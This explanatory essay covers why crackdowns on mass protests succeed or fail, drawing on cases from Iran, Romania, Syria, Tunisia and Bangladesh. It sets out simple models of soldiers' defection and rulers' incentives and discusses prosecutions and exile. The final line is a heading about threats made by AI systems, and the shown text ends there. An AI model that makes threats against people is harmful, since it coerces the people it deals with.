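Nonviolent campaigns did best in the 1990s, when up to 65 per cent succeeded. Harvard Magazine reported in 2025 that the rate since 2010 was still below 34 per cent. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, says that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. The Lab may be counting a narrower group of movements or using a stricter definition of success, so the two figures may not be comparable.

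In 2020 Chenoweth blamed the decline mainly on the movements themselves. The average campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but only 1.3 per cent since 2010. Chenoweth also argued that recent movements have relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes. By 2025 Chenoweth also stressed that fewer soldiers and police were changing sides.

The best-known conclusion from these data, that nonviolent campaigns work better than armed ones, is now in dispute. In a working paper, *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's original analysis and found misreported results, as well as estimates that shifted with modest changes to the statistical model. They claim only that the data don't establish a large advantage for nonviolence, not that it backfires.

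Their criticism matters less for the simpler finding that many governments have lost to mass campaigns. But even the simple success rates are a poor guide to a new protest's chances, because the data exclude any movement that the police crush before it reaches 1,000 people.

### What a list of fallen tyrants leaves out

Security forces fired on crowds under the Shah of Iran, Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania and Bashar al-Assad of Syria, and all three rulers fell. These cases alone can't show whether shooting protesters brings rulers down, because they leave out rulers whose forces also fired on crowds but who survived.

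Many regimes that used harsh repression fell, and many others survived. According to the Peace Science Digest, 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have faced lethal violence, up from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006. Suppose 100 governments face such campaigns, 92 of them kill protesters and 34 fall. If the killing made no difference to the outcome, about 31 of the 34 fallen governments and 61 of the 66 survivors would have killed protesters. Someone who studied only the fallen governments would find that 91 per cent had used lethal force and might blame it for their fall, even though 92 per cent of the survivors had used it too.

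Which regimes count as survivors also depends on when the list is made. Chenoweth (2011), in *Backfire in the Arab Spring*, grouped Syria with Tunisia and Egypt as countries where repression had not destroyed the protest movement and might have strengthened it. In 2020 Chenoweth named Syria's regime among those that had proved especially resilient, but it fell in December 2024. Both descriptions were reasonable at the time.

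The cases below are well known and not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often repression works. But they help explain how it stops working.

### Regimes that fell

In Iran, soldiers enforcing martial law fired on demonstrators in Tehran's Jaleh Square on 8 September 1978. The Shah's opponents said thousands had died, although a later count from the new regime's records found fewer than 100. Strikes spread through the autumn anyway, and when oil workers joined them the state lost much of its income. Conscripts began to desert. The Shah left the country on 16 January 1979. In February, air force technicians in Tehran fought units still loyal to him. On 11 February the generals declared the army neutral, and the Shah's government collapsed.

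The decisive confrontation in East Germany ended without a shot. By 9 October 1989 the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen in Leipzig, and a militia commander had threatened in the local newspaper to defend socialism with armed force. East German leaders had publicly defended that June's massacre in Beijing, so people had reason to believe the threat. About 70,000 people marched anyway. Local officials asked the party leadership in Berlin what to do, received no clear order in time, and told the police to hold back. The crowd was larger the following Monday, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Nobody gave an order to fire, so we can't know whether the police would have obeyed one.

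Ceaușescu did order his forces to shoot, and at first they obeyed. They fired on demonstrators in the city of Timișoara on 17 December 1989. Four days later he called a rally in Bucharest to show that he still had support, but part of the crowd jeered him on live television, and security forces killed dozens of people in the capital that night. The next morning the defence minister died of a gunshot wound. Many soldiers believed that Ceaușescu had ordered his death, though a later inquiry concluded that the minister had shot himself. The army stopped defending the regime, and Ceaușescu fled within hours. More than 1,000 people died in the revolution, most of them in the confused fighting after he fled.

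Tunisia's security forces also obeyed orders at first but later refused. In the first weeks of protest, from mid-December 2010, they mostly used water cannon, rubber bullets, beatings and arrests. Chenoweth recounts that they began to use live ammunition on 8 January 2011, and that snipers killed 21 protesters in the towns of Kasserine and Thala over the next five days. New demonstrations broke out across the country. President Ben Ali then ordered air strikes on dissidents, but the security forces refused to carry them out. He fled two days later. More than 200 civilians died in the uprising.

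Students in Bangladesh began protesting in July 2024 against a quota that reserved government jobs for the families of independence fighters. Police and ruling-party supporters attacked them, and the government imposed a curfew, cut off the internet and sent in the army. The UN human rights office estimated in February 2025 that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August 2024, and concluded that the security forces had shot most of them. Junior officers told the army chief they did not want to fire on civilians. When crowds marched on Dhaka on 5 August, most soldiers let them through, although some police kept shooting. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina left for India that day.

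Assad's regime in Syria lasted more than 13 years after its forces began shooting at demonstrators in March 2011. Thousands of soldiers deserted, but the most important units, whose officers came largely from Assad's own Alawite minority, stayed loyal. The protests turned into a civil war that killed several hundred thousand people. Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah sent fighters to help Assad, and Russia sent aircraft in 2015. But by late 2024, Russia was busy with its war in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Rebels launched an offensive towards Aleppo on 27 November. Assad raised career soldiers' pay by half the following week, but units kept abandoning their positions, and the rebels entered Damascus on 8 December almost unopposed.

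### Regimes that survived

The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, but crowds blocked the first troops, who turned back. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army near the capital, refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The leadership replaced him and later imprisoned him. It also brought in units from other parts of the country, which shot their way into the city centre on the night of 3 June. The government put the death toll at 200 to 300, while other estimates range from several hundred to several thousand.

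When protests began in Bahrain in February 2011, the police seemed unwilling to act against them. But on 17 February the police attacked the crowd at the Pearl Roundabout in the capital and killed several people, which brought out more protesters, as in Tunisia. On 15 March the king declared martial law and called in troops and police from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to Chenoweth, the foreign forces hesitated far less than the local police, partly because many of the protest leaders were Shia Muslims, and the opposition's activities came almost to a halt. More than 3.5 per cent of Bahrain's people had taken part, which makes the movement one of the few exceptions to Chenoweth's finding, presented in 2013, that movements of that size had almost always won.

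The Belarusian regime needed to kill very few people to survive the mass protests of 2020. Alexander Lukashenko claimed to have won the presidential election of 9 August with about 80 per cent of the vote. Over the next few days police detained some 7,000 protesters and beat many of them. Crowds of more than 100,000 still marched through Minsk, and some officers resigned, but the riot police stayed. Later that month Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said he had formed a police reserve that could go to Belarus if necessary, but it never had to go. The Belarusian police wore the movement down with tens of thousands of arrests over the following months.

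Myanmar's generals seized power on 1 February 2021, and their troops killed more than 100 people on a single day that March. Several thousand soldiers and police deserted, mostly alone or in small groups, but few whole units changed sides. The repression deterred people from marching, but many opponents took up arms instead. By the end of 2024 the army had lost large parts of the country but still held the capital and the biggest cities.

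The number of deaths doesn't distinguish the regimes that fell from those that survived. Lukashenko survived after his police killed only a handful of people, and the Chinese leadership survived after its troops killed hundreds or thousands. Ben Ali fell after about 200 deaths and Assad after several hundred thousand.

### The crackdowns of 2025 and 2026

Two African governments faced mass protests in late 2025. In Madagascar, demonstrations against power and water cuts began on 25 September, and at least 22 people died, according to the UN. On 11 October, an army unit called CAPSAT announced it would not shoot at protesters and joined them. The president fled, and a colonel from the unit took power within days. In Tanzania, security forces shot at people protesting against the 29 October election, and the authorities cut off the internet. The UN human rights office said hundreds may have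 died. The security forces kept obeying orders, and President Samia Suluhu Hassan stayed in office.

The largest recent crackdown was in Iran. Protests began on 28 December 2025 after the currency collapsed, and spread to at least 46 cities (UN News, 2026). More than 40 people had reportedly died by 7 January. On the evening of 8 January the authorities cut off internet and mobile connections. Eyewitnesses in smaller cities told the Center for Human Rights in Iran that shoot-to-kill orders went out between 8 and 9 p.m. that evening, followed by attacks with snipers and heavy machine guns (*Unreported Atrocities*, 2026). The Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, and their volunteer militia, the Basij, did most of the killing.

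Sources disagree on the death toll. Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, disputed the government's first official figure the day after the government released it (*Iran Protests Death Toll*, 2026). In September the group published a list of named victims. *Iran protest death toll exposed* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes that list and a higher count by the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA).

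| Count | Date in 2026 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 21 January | 3,117 |
| Iran Human Rights | 22 January | At least 3,428 |
| HRANA | February | Over 7,000, with nearly 12,000 more cases under review |
| Iran Human Rights, named victims only | September | Over 4,200 |

The official figure includes members of the security forces, but by the government's own count this crackdown was still far bloodier than those in Tunisia or Bangladesh. In January the chair of a UN fact-finding mission called it the deadliest crackdown on protesters since the 1979 revolution, according to Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown* (2026).

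Of the victims on Iran Human Rights' list whose date of death is known, 91 per cent died on 8 or 9 January. The Center for Human Rights in Iran reported that the killings and the mass arrests that followed had terrorised whole communities into silence. This fits Zhukov's finding that extreme violence can suppress resistance where moderate violence increases it. But HRANA recorded more than 53,000 arrests, so some of the silence was due to detention rather than fear.

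On 28 February Israeli and American air strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. The regime survived his death and has kept punishing the protesters. In October the Reuters report *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) described the search for them as the start of a new era of repression. On 8 November the judiciary announced that it had executed three men over the January protests in Karaj, near Tehran. Courts have sentenced at least 121 people to death over the protests, according to a rights group cited in *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026).

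American threats may have delayed some executions. A British government briefing, *Country bulletin Iran*, cites reports that Iran halted the executions of more than 800 protesters after the United States threatened to intervene. Weeks later the United States attacked anyway. The executions resumed, possibly for other reasons, but a government that has already suffered the threatened harm has less to gain by holding back.

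Iran's rulers have so far survived both the protests and the war, but Syria's example is a reason not to assume they will last.

### When soldiers and police refuse

A ruler who threatens a crowd needs thousands of people to carry out the threat. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* concludes that protest campaigns can bring down regimes, but usually only if the military permits it.

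A soldier with orders to shoot is also under threat. His commanders will punish him if he refuses and the regime survives, while a new government may punish him if he shoots and the regime falls. A simple model combines these risks. Let p be his estimate of the chance that the regime survives, W the value of keeping his job and pay, C the punishment for refusing, L the punishment a new government would give him for shooting, and M the distress of shooting at the crowd. On average, shooting brings him pW − (1 − p)L − M, and refusing brings him −pC. He does better by obeying if

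p > (L + M) / (W + C + L)

Suppose that W is 20, C is 80, L is 50 and M is 10. He will obey if he thinks the regime's chance of surviving is above 60 / 150, or 40 per cent. The table shows how this threshold changes with his circumstances.

| Soldier | Chance of survival needed for him to obey |
|---|---|
| Ordinary soldier facing strangers | 40% |
| The same soldier, facing people he may know (M = 40) | 60% |
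| Ordinary soldier facing strangers, with W doubled by a pay rise | 35% |
| Foreign soldier who can go home if the regime falls (L = 0) | 10% |
| Officer whom a new government would punish equally even if he refused | 10% |

Police ties to the crowd mattered in Serbia in 2000, when officers outside the presidential palace in Belgrade ignored an order to fire. According to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth often recounts their later explanations, such as "I thought I saw my friend in the crowd". The Chinese leadership made such ties less likely by using troops from other regions. Chenoweth argues that crowds can also make refusal easier by staying peaceful, because soldiers who aren't in danger can remain neutral. But Bahrain's protesters lost even though they did not respond with violence.

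Higher pay helps keep soldiers loyal, but in the model, doubling the value of a soldier's job lowers the limit by only five points. A raise is also worth little to a soldier who expects the regime to fall within the month, which may be why Assad's late raise didn't save his.

Foreign troops have fewer ties to the crowd and less to fear from a new government, but using them doesn't guarantee that a regime will survive. Muammar Qaddafi flew mercenaries into eastern Libya in February 2011, after soldiers and police there had joined the uprising. Chenoweth notes that mercenaries are expensive and that their violence deeply offended many Libyans. Qaddafi's opponents took the capital in August, helped by months of NATO air strikes.

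The officer in the last row has the same limit as the foreigner because changing sides wouldn't save him. A ruler can therefore gain by involving his officers in crimes that no successor would forgive. The opposition, in turn, has to assure those officers that they will be safe if they stop shooting. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that officers promoted for performance rather than politics may be less willing to attack protesters. This is presumably because such officers can expect to keep their careers under another government.

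Soldiers' expectations can change within days, unlike their pay or family ties. Suppose half of a garrison will obey only if they think the regime has at least a 40 per cent chance of surviving, while the other half, who grew up in the city, need that chance to be at least 60 per cent. While everyone puts it at 65 per cent, they all obey. If news of a minister's death cuts that estimate to 55 per cent, the local half refuses. Their refusal makes the regime look weaker, and once the estimate falls below 40 per cent, the rest refuse too. Some soldiers' refusal can thus lead others to refuse, much as some people's protests lead others to join them. This would explain why Tunisian forces shot people one week and rejected an order the next, and why an army that had fought for 13 years in Syria collapsed in less than two weeks.

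The model leaves out a lot. Soldiers act in units, and a commander who refuses may lead hundreds of others to refuse too or, like Xu, be replaced. Many soldiers probably never make this kind of calculation.

Statistical estimates suggest that defection strongly affects whether a regime falls. Smithey and Kurtz, in *Rethinking Repression*, report Chenoweth's finding that when a foreign ally abandons a regime and its security forces and elites also defect, the smallest campaigns have about a 45 per cent chance of success and the largest about 85 per cent. Chenoweth also found that defections were more likely when repression received more media coverage. Iran's blackout may therefore have helped to keep the security forces loyal as well as to disorganise the protesters.

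These estimates probably exaggerate how much defection causes success. Soldiers are more likely to change sides when they expect the regime to fall, and those who switch on the last day count as defectors even though they have little influence on the result. Defection is also easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Chenoweth writes that few experts would have guessed before 2011 that the Egyptian army would stay "neutral" in an uprising against Mubarak. The army stood by while his supporters attacked the crowds in Cairo, and on 10 February it told him to leave.

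Regimes have learned from such cases. According to Harvard Magazine, they train soldiers and police to resist the impulse that stopped the Serbian police, purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, and sometimes leave the worst repression to mercenaries. This may partly explain why mass campaigns now succeed less often.

### Economic crisis, foreign patrons and rulers who held back

Economic trouble is another possible explanation for the fall of these regimes, but a crisis probably does more to start protests than to decide how they end, except when the state can no longer pay its soldiers properly. Djuve and colleagues found that low income and slow or negative growth made regimes of all kinds more likely to break down, and that low income in particular was associated with popular uprisings. However, Iran's regime survived the collapse of its currency in the winter of 2025–26, with inflation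 near 40 per cent, while the government of Bangladesh fell when its economy was still growing.

The loss of a foreign patron explains more. Soviet troops had rescued East Germany's rulers in 1953, but in 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made it clear that they would not do so again. Outside help saved the king of Bahrain and kept Assad in power for years, but Assad fell when his allies could no longer provide enough. Chenoweth estimates that the withdrawal of an ally roughly doubled the chance of success for the largest campaigns. This explanation is compatible with defection, because a patron can supply the troops, or at least the confidence, that a ruler lacks at home. It fits Romania less well, because Ceaușescu had kept his distance from Moscow and Soviet troops had left in 1958.

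Perhaps some rulers fell because they chose not to shoot. *Democracy by Mistake (2020)* examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that theories in which rulers deliberately share or give up power may explain up to about a third of them. Leipzig is the most likely example among the cases here. The Shah is harder to classify because on 6 November 1978 he both appointed a military government and told Iranians on television that he had heard the message of their revolution. In Lichbach's model, such inconsistency increases dissent. Ceaușescu and Ben Ali did choose to shoot, but their forces stopped obeying them.

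It is also hard to tell whether a ruler held back out of restraint or because he feared his soldiers would disobey. If soldiers publicly ignore an order to shoot, they show that the threat behind it is empty, so a ruler who expects them to refuse has good reason not to give the order. He can later say that he wanted to avoid bloodshed, and historians may never find out whether he doubted that anyone would shoot.

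## What rulers themselves fear and whether it restrains them

A ruler who orders his soldiers to shoot has to think about what will happen to him if they refuse. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) traced 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. He separated those who left office under their country's rules, for instance after losing an election, from those who left in breach of the rules, usually through a coup, revolt or assassination. He then recorded the worst thing that happened to each leader in the following year.

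Only 8 per cent of the leaders who left office under the rules suffered exile, prison or death. Of those who left irregularly, 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent went to prison or house arrest, 18 per cent lost their lives and 20 per cent escaped punishment. The count leaves out trials that began more than a year after a leader left office, so it understates what some leaders faced.

Rulers who seized power have the most reason to worry. According to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, 51 per cent of leaders who took office irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also left irregularly (158 of 308), compared with 14 per cent of leaders who took office under the rules.

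These odds can affect how a ruler governs. In earlier work, Goemans found that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing because they feared what would happen to them after a defeat. He later found that defeat in a war or crisis makes irregular removal more likely, but not regular removal. An elected prime minister who loses a war can usually expect to retire safely, while a dictator who loses one may be executed. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans incorporated this difference into a formal model in which leaders make concessions more readily when losing office is less dangerous for them.

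Fear for their own safety can also lead rulers to start wars. In 1978 Idi Amin of Uganda sent troops into Tanzania in pursuit of mutineers. Goemans reports that contemporaries agreed that his main motive was to deal with the threat from his own army.

### Too little repression and too much

A dictator can lose power to his own soldiers or to the public, and what protects him from one may provoke the other. Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood (2021), in *Tenure through Tyranny?*, argue that generals want order and will remove a ruler who seems too weak to keep it, while violence that seems out of proportion drives ordinary people into the street. In their model, a ruler's total danger is proportional to

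α / R + β × R²

where R is the level of repression from 0 to 1, α is how strongly the army wants repression and β is how strongly the public resents it. The first term is the danger of a coup, which falls as repression increases. The second is the danger of revolution, which rises. The table shows the result when α is 1 and β is 4.

| Level of repression | Danger of a coup | Danger of revolution | Total |
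|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 3.58 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

This ruler is safest at a repression level of 0.5. If the army becomes more hard-line and α rises to about 3.4, the safest level rises to 0.75. A ruler may therefore repress more because he fears his generals, even if the protesters are no more dangerous than before.

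To test the argument, Davenport and colleagues studied 69 African and Latin American states from 1990 to 2006, with 246 periods of rule and almost 11,000 months of data. They first estimated how many acts of repression a government would normally commit in a month, given recent protests and violence and the country's wealth, population and institutions. They subtracted this estimate from the actual number to get the month's unexpected repression. For example, if a government would normally commit two acts and committed five, its unexpected repression was three. They then estimated the effect of unexpected repression in one month on the risk of a coup or revolution in the next.

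| Repression compared with what was expected | Risk of a coup by the 40th month in office | Risk of revolution by the 40th month in office |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 fewer acts a month | Nearly 4% | Almost zero |
| 0.8 more acts a month | Almost zero | About 1.5% |

The two effects may explain why one earlier study found that violent repression made no difference to how long leaders survived. If repression lowers one risk and raises the other, the two changes can cancel out.

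The estimates rest on only a handful of coups and revolutions in 246 periods of rule. They also don't prove that weak repression causes coups, because officers already planning a coup may be slow to carry out the ruler's orders. But generals have sometimes cited weak repression as a reason to take power. In July 1999, during student protests in Tehran, commanders of Iran's Revolutionary Guards wrote to President Mohammad Khatami that they would take control if his government did not show the resolve to suppress the protests.

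### The dictator's dilemma

A ruler needs to know what his generals and the public think of him to find the safest level of repression, but fear gives them a reason to lie. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more power a ruler has to punish disloyalty, the less he can trust anyone who claims to be loyal. Ordinary citizens hide their views from him (preference falsification), and his ministers and generals have even more to lose by being honest.

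Suppose 20 of a ruler's 100 senior officers would join a coup. If he punishes every sign of disloyalty, all 100 will praise him, and he learns nothing from their praise because each officer who gives it still has a 20 per cent chance of being disloyal. If he were milder, half of the disloyal officers might complain openly. Of the 90 who still praised him, only 10 would be disloyal, or about 11 per cent.

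The ruler can use informers, but they make mistakes. If they accuse 90 per cent of his 20 disloyal officers and 10 per cent of his 80 loyal ones, he will purge 18 plotters and 8 loyal men. The purge removes most of the immediate danger, but the remaining officers learn that loyalty may not protect them. Some might then join a plot for their own safety.

Advisers can mislead a ruler without wanting to overthrow him. An official who reports that the harvest has failed or that conscripts are deserting risks taking the blame, so he may say nothing. Nicolae Ceaușescu probably would not have put his last rally on live television if someone had told him how the crowd felt.

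Wintrobe concluded that dictators can't rely on repression alone and must also buy loyalty by paying important supporters more than they could earn under anyone else. This gives even an officer who dislikes the ruler something to lose in a coup. But a ruler who can't tell which officers are loyal has to overpay many who would have supported him anyway. The theory is hard to test because researchers rarely have reliable records of what a dictator believed and what his advisers kept from him.

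### Whether the prospect of trial deters atrocities

Coups and revolutions threaten any ruler, but criminal courts, at least in principle, threaten only those who have committed atrocities. Before the 1970s, a head of state had almost no chance of facing such a court, apart from the trials that followed the Second World War. *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions* (Sikkink and Kim, 2009) cites a count of 43 human rights prosecutions of heads of state from the start of 1990 to mid-2008. If leaders lost office at the average rate in Goemans's data, about 430 did so in that period, or roughly ten for every prosecution. The risk was probably higher for rulers who had committed atrocities, because many of the leaders who lost office had not.

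Sikkink and Kim compared 100 countries that had gone through a political transition, such as from dictatorship to democracy. Those that prosecuted officials for torture, killings, disappearances or political imprisonment were less repressive afterwards than those that didn't, and more prosecutions went with less repression. Countries whose neighbours prosecuted officials were also less repressive, which suggests officials may learn from trials abroad. According to The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, countries that don't prosecute anyone appear to benefit once four or more of their neighbours prosecute officials.

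Sikkink and Kim counted arrests and indictments as well as trials, because an official can lose money, freedom and prestige without being convicted. In *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?* (Kim and Sikkink, 2012), they found that prosecutions were especially effective against torture.

It is less clear that fear caused the improvement. A government that can put its generals on trial probably already controls its army, and might have had less repression even without trials. Sikkink and Kim also found improvements after truth commissions, official inquiries that investigate past abuses but can't punish anyone. They took this as evidence that social pressure works alongside punishment, but governments that were already improving may also have been more likely to hold both trials and inquiries. Because every country in the study had been through a transition,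 the results are weak evidence about dictators still in power.

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which began work in 2002, tries individuals, including heads of state, for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest people. *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons 2016) distinguishes prosecutorial deterrence, the fear of trial and official punishment, from social deterrence, the fear of losing support at home or abroad. For example, a government that depends on foreign aid may fear losing it long before anyone is likely to arrest its president.

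Jo and Simmons studied the intentional killing of civilians in countries with recent civil wars, using data from 1989 to 2011. They found that the International Criminal Court deterred some governments and some rebel groups that wanted to be seen as legitimate, but its effect on rebels was weaker on average. The court had little effect in Sudan or Libya, although prosecutors had indicted people in both.

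Their working paper claimed that joining the court reduced a government's killings of civilians by 60 per cent on average. *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first*, published on openDemocracy and OpenGlobalRights, called the methods behind this figure "shaky". It also pointed out that killings in many of the countries had begun to fall a year or so before they joined. A government that has stopped killing civilians risks little by joining, so lower violence may have led to membership. The court could still have helped such governments keep their promise.

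International pressure can also fail because of what it leads the public to believe. In *Institutions, Repression and the Spread of Protest*, Shadmehr and Boleslavsky model a public that can't tell whether a suppressed protest movement wanted useful reforms or harmful ones. Suppose there are 50 movements of each kind, and the government suppresses all the harmful ones. If the public revolts once more than a third of the suppressed movements are useful, the government can safely suppress 25 useful ones, a third of the 75 suppressed. If foreign pressure then blocks 40 per cent of the government's attempts to suppress useful movements, the government can target about 42 and still suppress 25, so the pressure achieves nothing. Pressure that blocked 60 per cent would reduce repression, because the government could suppress only 20 useful movements even if it targeted all 50. In the full model,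 weak pressure can even increase repression, because the public assumes that any movement the government still managed to suppress probably deserved it.

### Exile and amnesty

The threat of trial may also make a ruler who has already committed atrocities less willing to give up power. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera and Idi Amin to Saudi Arabia. Then in October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, in London. He was the first former leader to be arrested in a foreign country for international human rights crimes.

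Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, compared leaders who had presided over mass atrocities with other leaders. Before 1998, both groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, those responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to go into exile. In a later book, *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric found that these leaders also fight longer civil wars.

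A simple model shows why. Suppose a ruler facing a rebellion values staying in power at 100 and would lose 200 if the rebels captured him. A safe exile is worth 0 to him. If exile carries an expected loss of E, because the host country may hand him over for trial, he does better to fight on if his chance of winning is above

(200 − E) / 300

| Chance that exile ends in a trial as bad as capture | Chance of winning above which he fights on |
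|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 0% |

A ruler who is certain to face trial abroad has no reason to leave, however badly the war is going. The prospect of harsher treatment by the rebels, by contrast, makes exile more attractive. His choice depends on how much safer he would be if he left, just as any target of a threat needs assurance that he will be better off if he complies.

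Charles Taylor's case may have made promises of safe exile less credible. He gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria, which handed him over three years later. An international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Muammar Qaddafi stayed in Libya in 2011 until rebels captured and killed him.

Krcmaric's comparison with other leaders makes it unlikely that exile just became less common for all leaders after 1998. However, the end of the Cold War may have affected brutal leaders differently from others, since the superpowers no longer had the same reason to shelter brutal allies. Exile also remains possible for rulers whose allies will take them in. In 2018 Krcmaric named Bashar al-Assad among the rulers who preferred to stay in power, but when rebels reached Damascus in December 2024, Assad fled to Russia, which is not a member of the ICC.

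Sikkink disagrees that prosecutions make wars worse. She found that prosecutions during civil wars did not worsen human rights, according to David Scheffer's review of her book *The Justice Cascade*. Jo and Simmons argue that critics contradict themselves when they call the court too weak to deter atrocities but strong enough to make rulers keep fighting.

The two claims may be compatible, because a ruler faces a higher risk of trial when he considers leaving power than when he considers ordering a massacre. Suppose he has a 30 per cent chance of ever losing power and a 20 per cent chance of trial if he does. When he decides whether to order a massacre, his risk of trial is only 6 per cent, and the trial may be decades away. When he later considers exile, the risk is 20 per cent and immediate. The court could therefore do more to keep a guilty ruler in power than to deter the massacre. Krcmaric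 thinks it does both. One of his cases, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2021), is Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, who fled an uprising in 2014 without committing a mass atrocity, though his army's unwillingness to save him may have mattered as much as any court.

An amnesty, which protects people from prosecution at home, raises a similar problem. During a war, promising a ruler an amnesty may be worth it if that persuades him to stop fighting. But if future rulers expect the same offer, the threat of trial won't deter them. Any threat has this problem if the person making it would rather back down when the time comes. A court that ignores amnesties makes the threat more believable, but it also leaves negotiators with less to offer.

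Amnesties don't always last, either. Argentina's Congress annulled its amnesty laws in 2003, and courts convicted many former officers. The Journalist's Resource reports that prosecutions have grown alongside amnesty laws without replacing them. A ruler who accepts an amnesty therefore can't be sure a later government will respect it.

Offering a ruler safe exile may end one war but make another more likely. Krcmaric argues in *I'll Be Back?* that former rulers can stir up conflict at home from abroad.

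### Rulers on trial since 2025

As president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, Rodrigo Duterte openly threatened to kill drug dealers. Police reported killing more than 6,000 people in his campaign against drugs, and human rights groups put the total as high as 30,000. Leila de Lima, an opposition politician his government had jailed, said critics had warned him he would one day face the International Criminal Court (ICC), according to Common Dreams' *ICC Charges Ex-Philippines President and Trump Darling Duterte With Drug War Murders*. He continued the campaign and took the Philippines out of the court in March 2019, though the court kept its jurisdiction over earlier crimes.

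Duterte had reason to think he was safe. His daughter Sara became vice-president in 2022 as an ally of the new president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who said the government would not help the International Criminal Court (ICC). Then the two families fell out. In March 2025 police arrested Duterte at Manila airport and put him on a plane to The Hague. In April 2026 ICC judges confirmed all the charges and the court's appeal judges upheld its jurisdiction, according to Africanews' *Philippines' ex-president Duterte to face ICC trial for crimes against humanity* (2026).

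Duterte's trial opened on 30 November 2026, and he pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses about 84 murders and two attempted murders, which they describe as a sample of the killings, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court over drug crackdown* (2026). The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

The warnings didn't stop Duterte, but we can't tell from his case whether his arrest has frightened anyone else. Other rulers have recently faced courts for crimes ranging from mass killing to attempts to keep power.

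| Former ruler | What happened | How the authorities reached the ruler, or failed to |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Kabila, DR Congo | Military court sentenced him to death in September 2025 | Tried in his absence |
| Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil | Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in September 2025 for plotting a coup | Lost the 2022 election |
| Sheikh Hasina, Bangladesh | Tribunal sentenced her to death in November 2025 for the killings of 2024 | Tried in her absence, as she had fled to India |
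| Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela | Pleaded not guilty to drug charges in New York in January 2026 | US forces seized him in Caracas |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea | Court sentenced him to life in February 2026 for insurrection | Lost office after declaring martial law |

In each case, the chance of punishment depended on politics as well as evidence. Maduro had turned down the kind of exit an American official once suggested, a quiet retirement on a beach far from Venezuela. The ICC has sought Vladimir Putin's arrest since March 2023, but Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited in 2024.

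The ICC's future is also uncertain, so a ruler planning a massacre today may doubt that the court will still exist when he leaves office. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, his two deputies and six judges, according to NZ Herald's *Duterte charged with crimes against humanity at international court*. CBS News' *Philippines ex-President Rodrigo Duterte goes on trial for the alleged mass killing* reports that the Trump administration has vowed to dismantle the court "brick by brick".

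### A severe penalty with an uncertain chance

Jo and Simmons point out that research on ordinary crime suggests the ICC's lack of a death penalty matters less than the low chance of arrest. Some critics argue that the court can't deter atrocities without the death penalty, but life in prison is already close to the worst that a ruler in his seventies can suffer. A harsher penalty also doesn't limit the number of victims. If 84 murders are enough for a life sentence, a ruler who has already ordered that many has no more to fear from the court if he orders thousands.

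It is harder to raise the chance of punishment for rulers than for burglars, because a ruler may avoid trial by killing the people who would have removed him from power. Suppose he has a 40 per cent chance of being overthrown if he tolerates a protest movement, and a 20 per cent chance if his soldiers shoot the protesters. The table shows his overall chance of punishment under three assumptions about what happens to overthrown rulers. The first uses Goemans's figure for irregular removals.

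| What happens to overthrown rulers | Chance of punishment if he doesn't shoot | Chance of punishment if he shoots |
|---|---|---|
| 80% suffer punishment, whatever they did | 32% | 16% |
| All who shot suffer punishment, and 80% of the others | 32% | 20% |
| All who shot suffer punishment, and 10% of the others | 4% | 20% |

In the second row, a court catches every guilty ruler who loses power, but a ruler is still safer if he shoots. He has a reason to hold back only in the third row, where a ruler who didn't shoot can expect to retire in peace. Even then, he might accept the higher risk of punishment for a better chance of staying in power. If shooting makes his overthrow more likely, as it may have done in Tunisia, he would have a reason to hold back without any court.

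An international court can make killing riskier for rulers, but it can do little to keep them safe if they refrain. Their safety depends on whoever takes power next, and coup leaders often have their own reasons for wanting their predecessor in prison or dead.

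## Threats that AI systems have made, and how their targets responded

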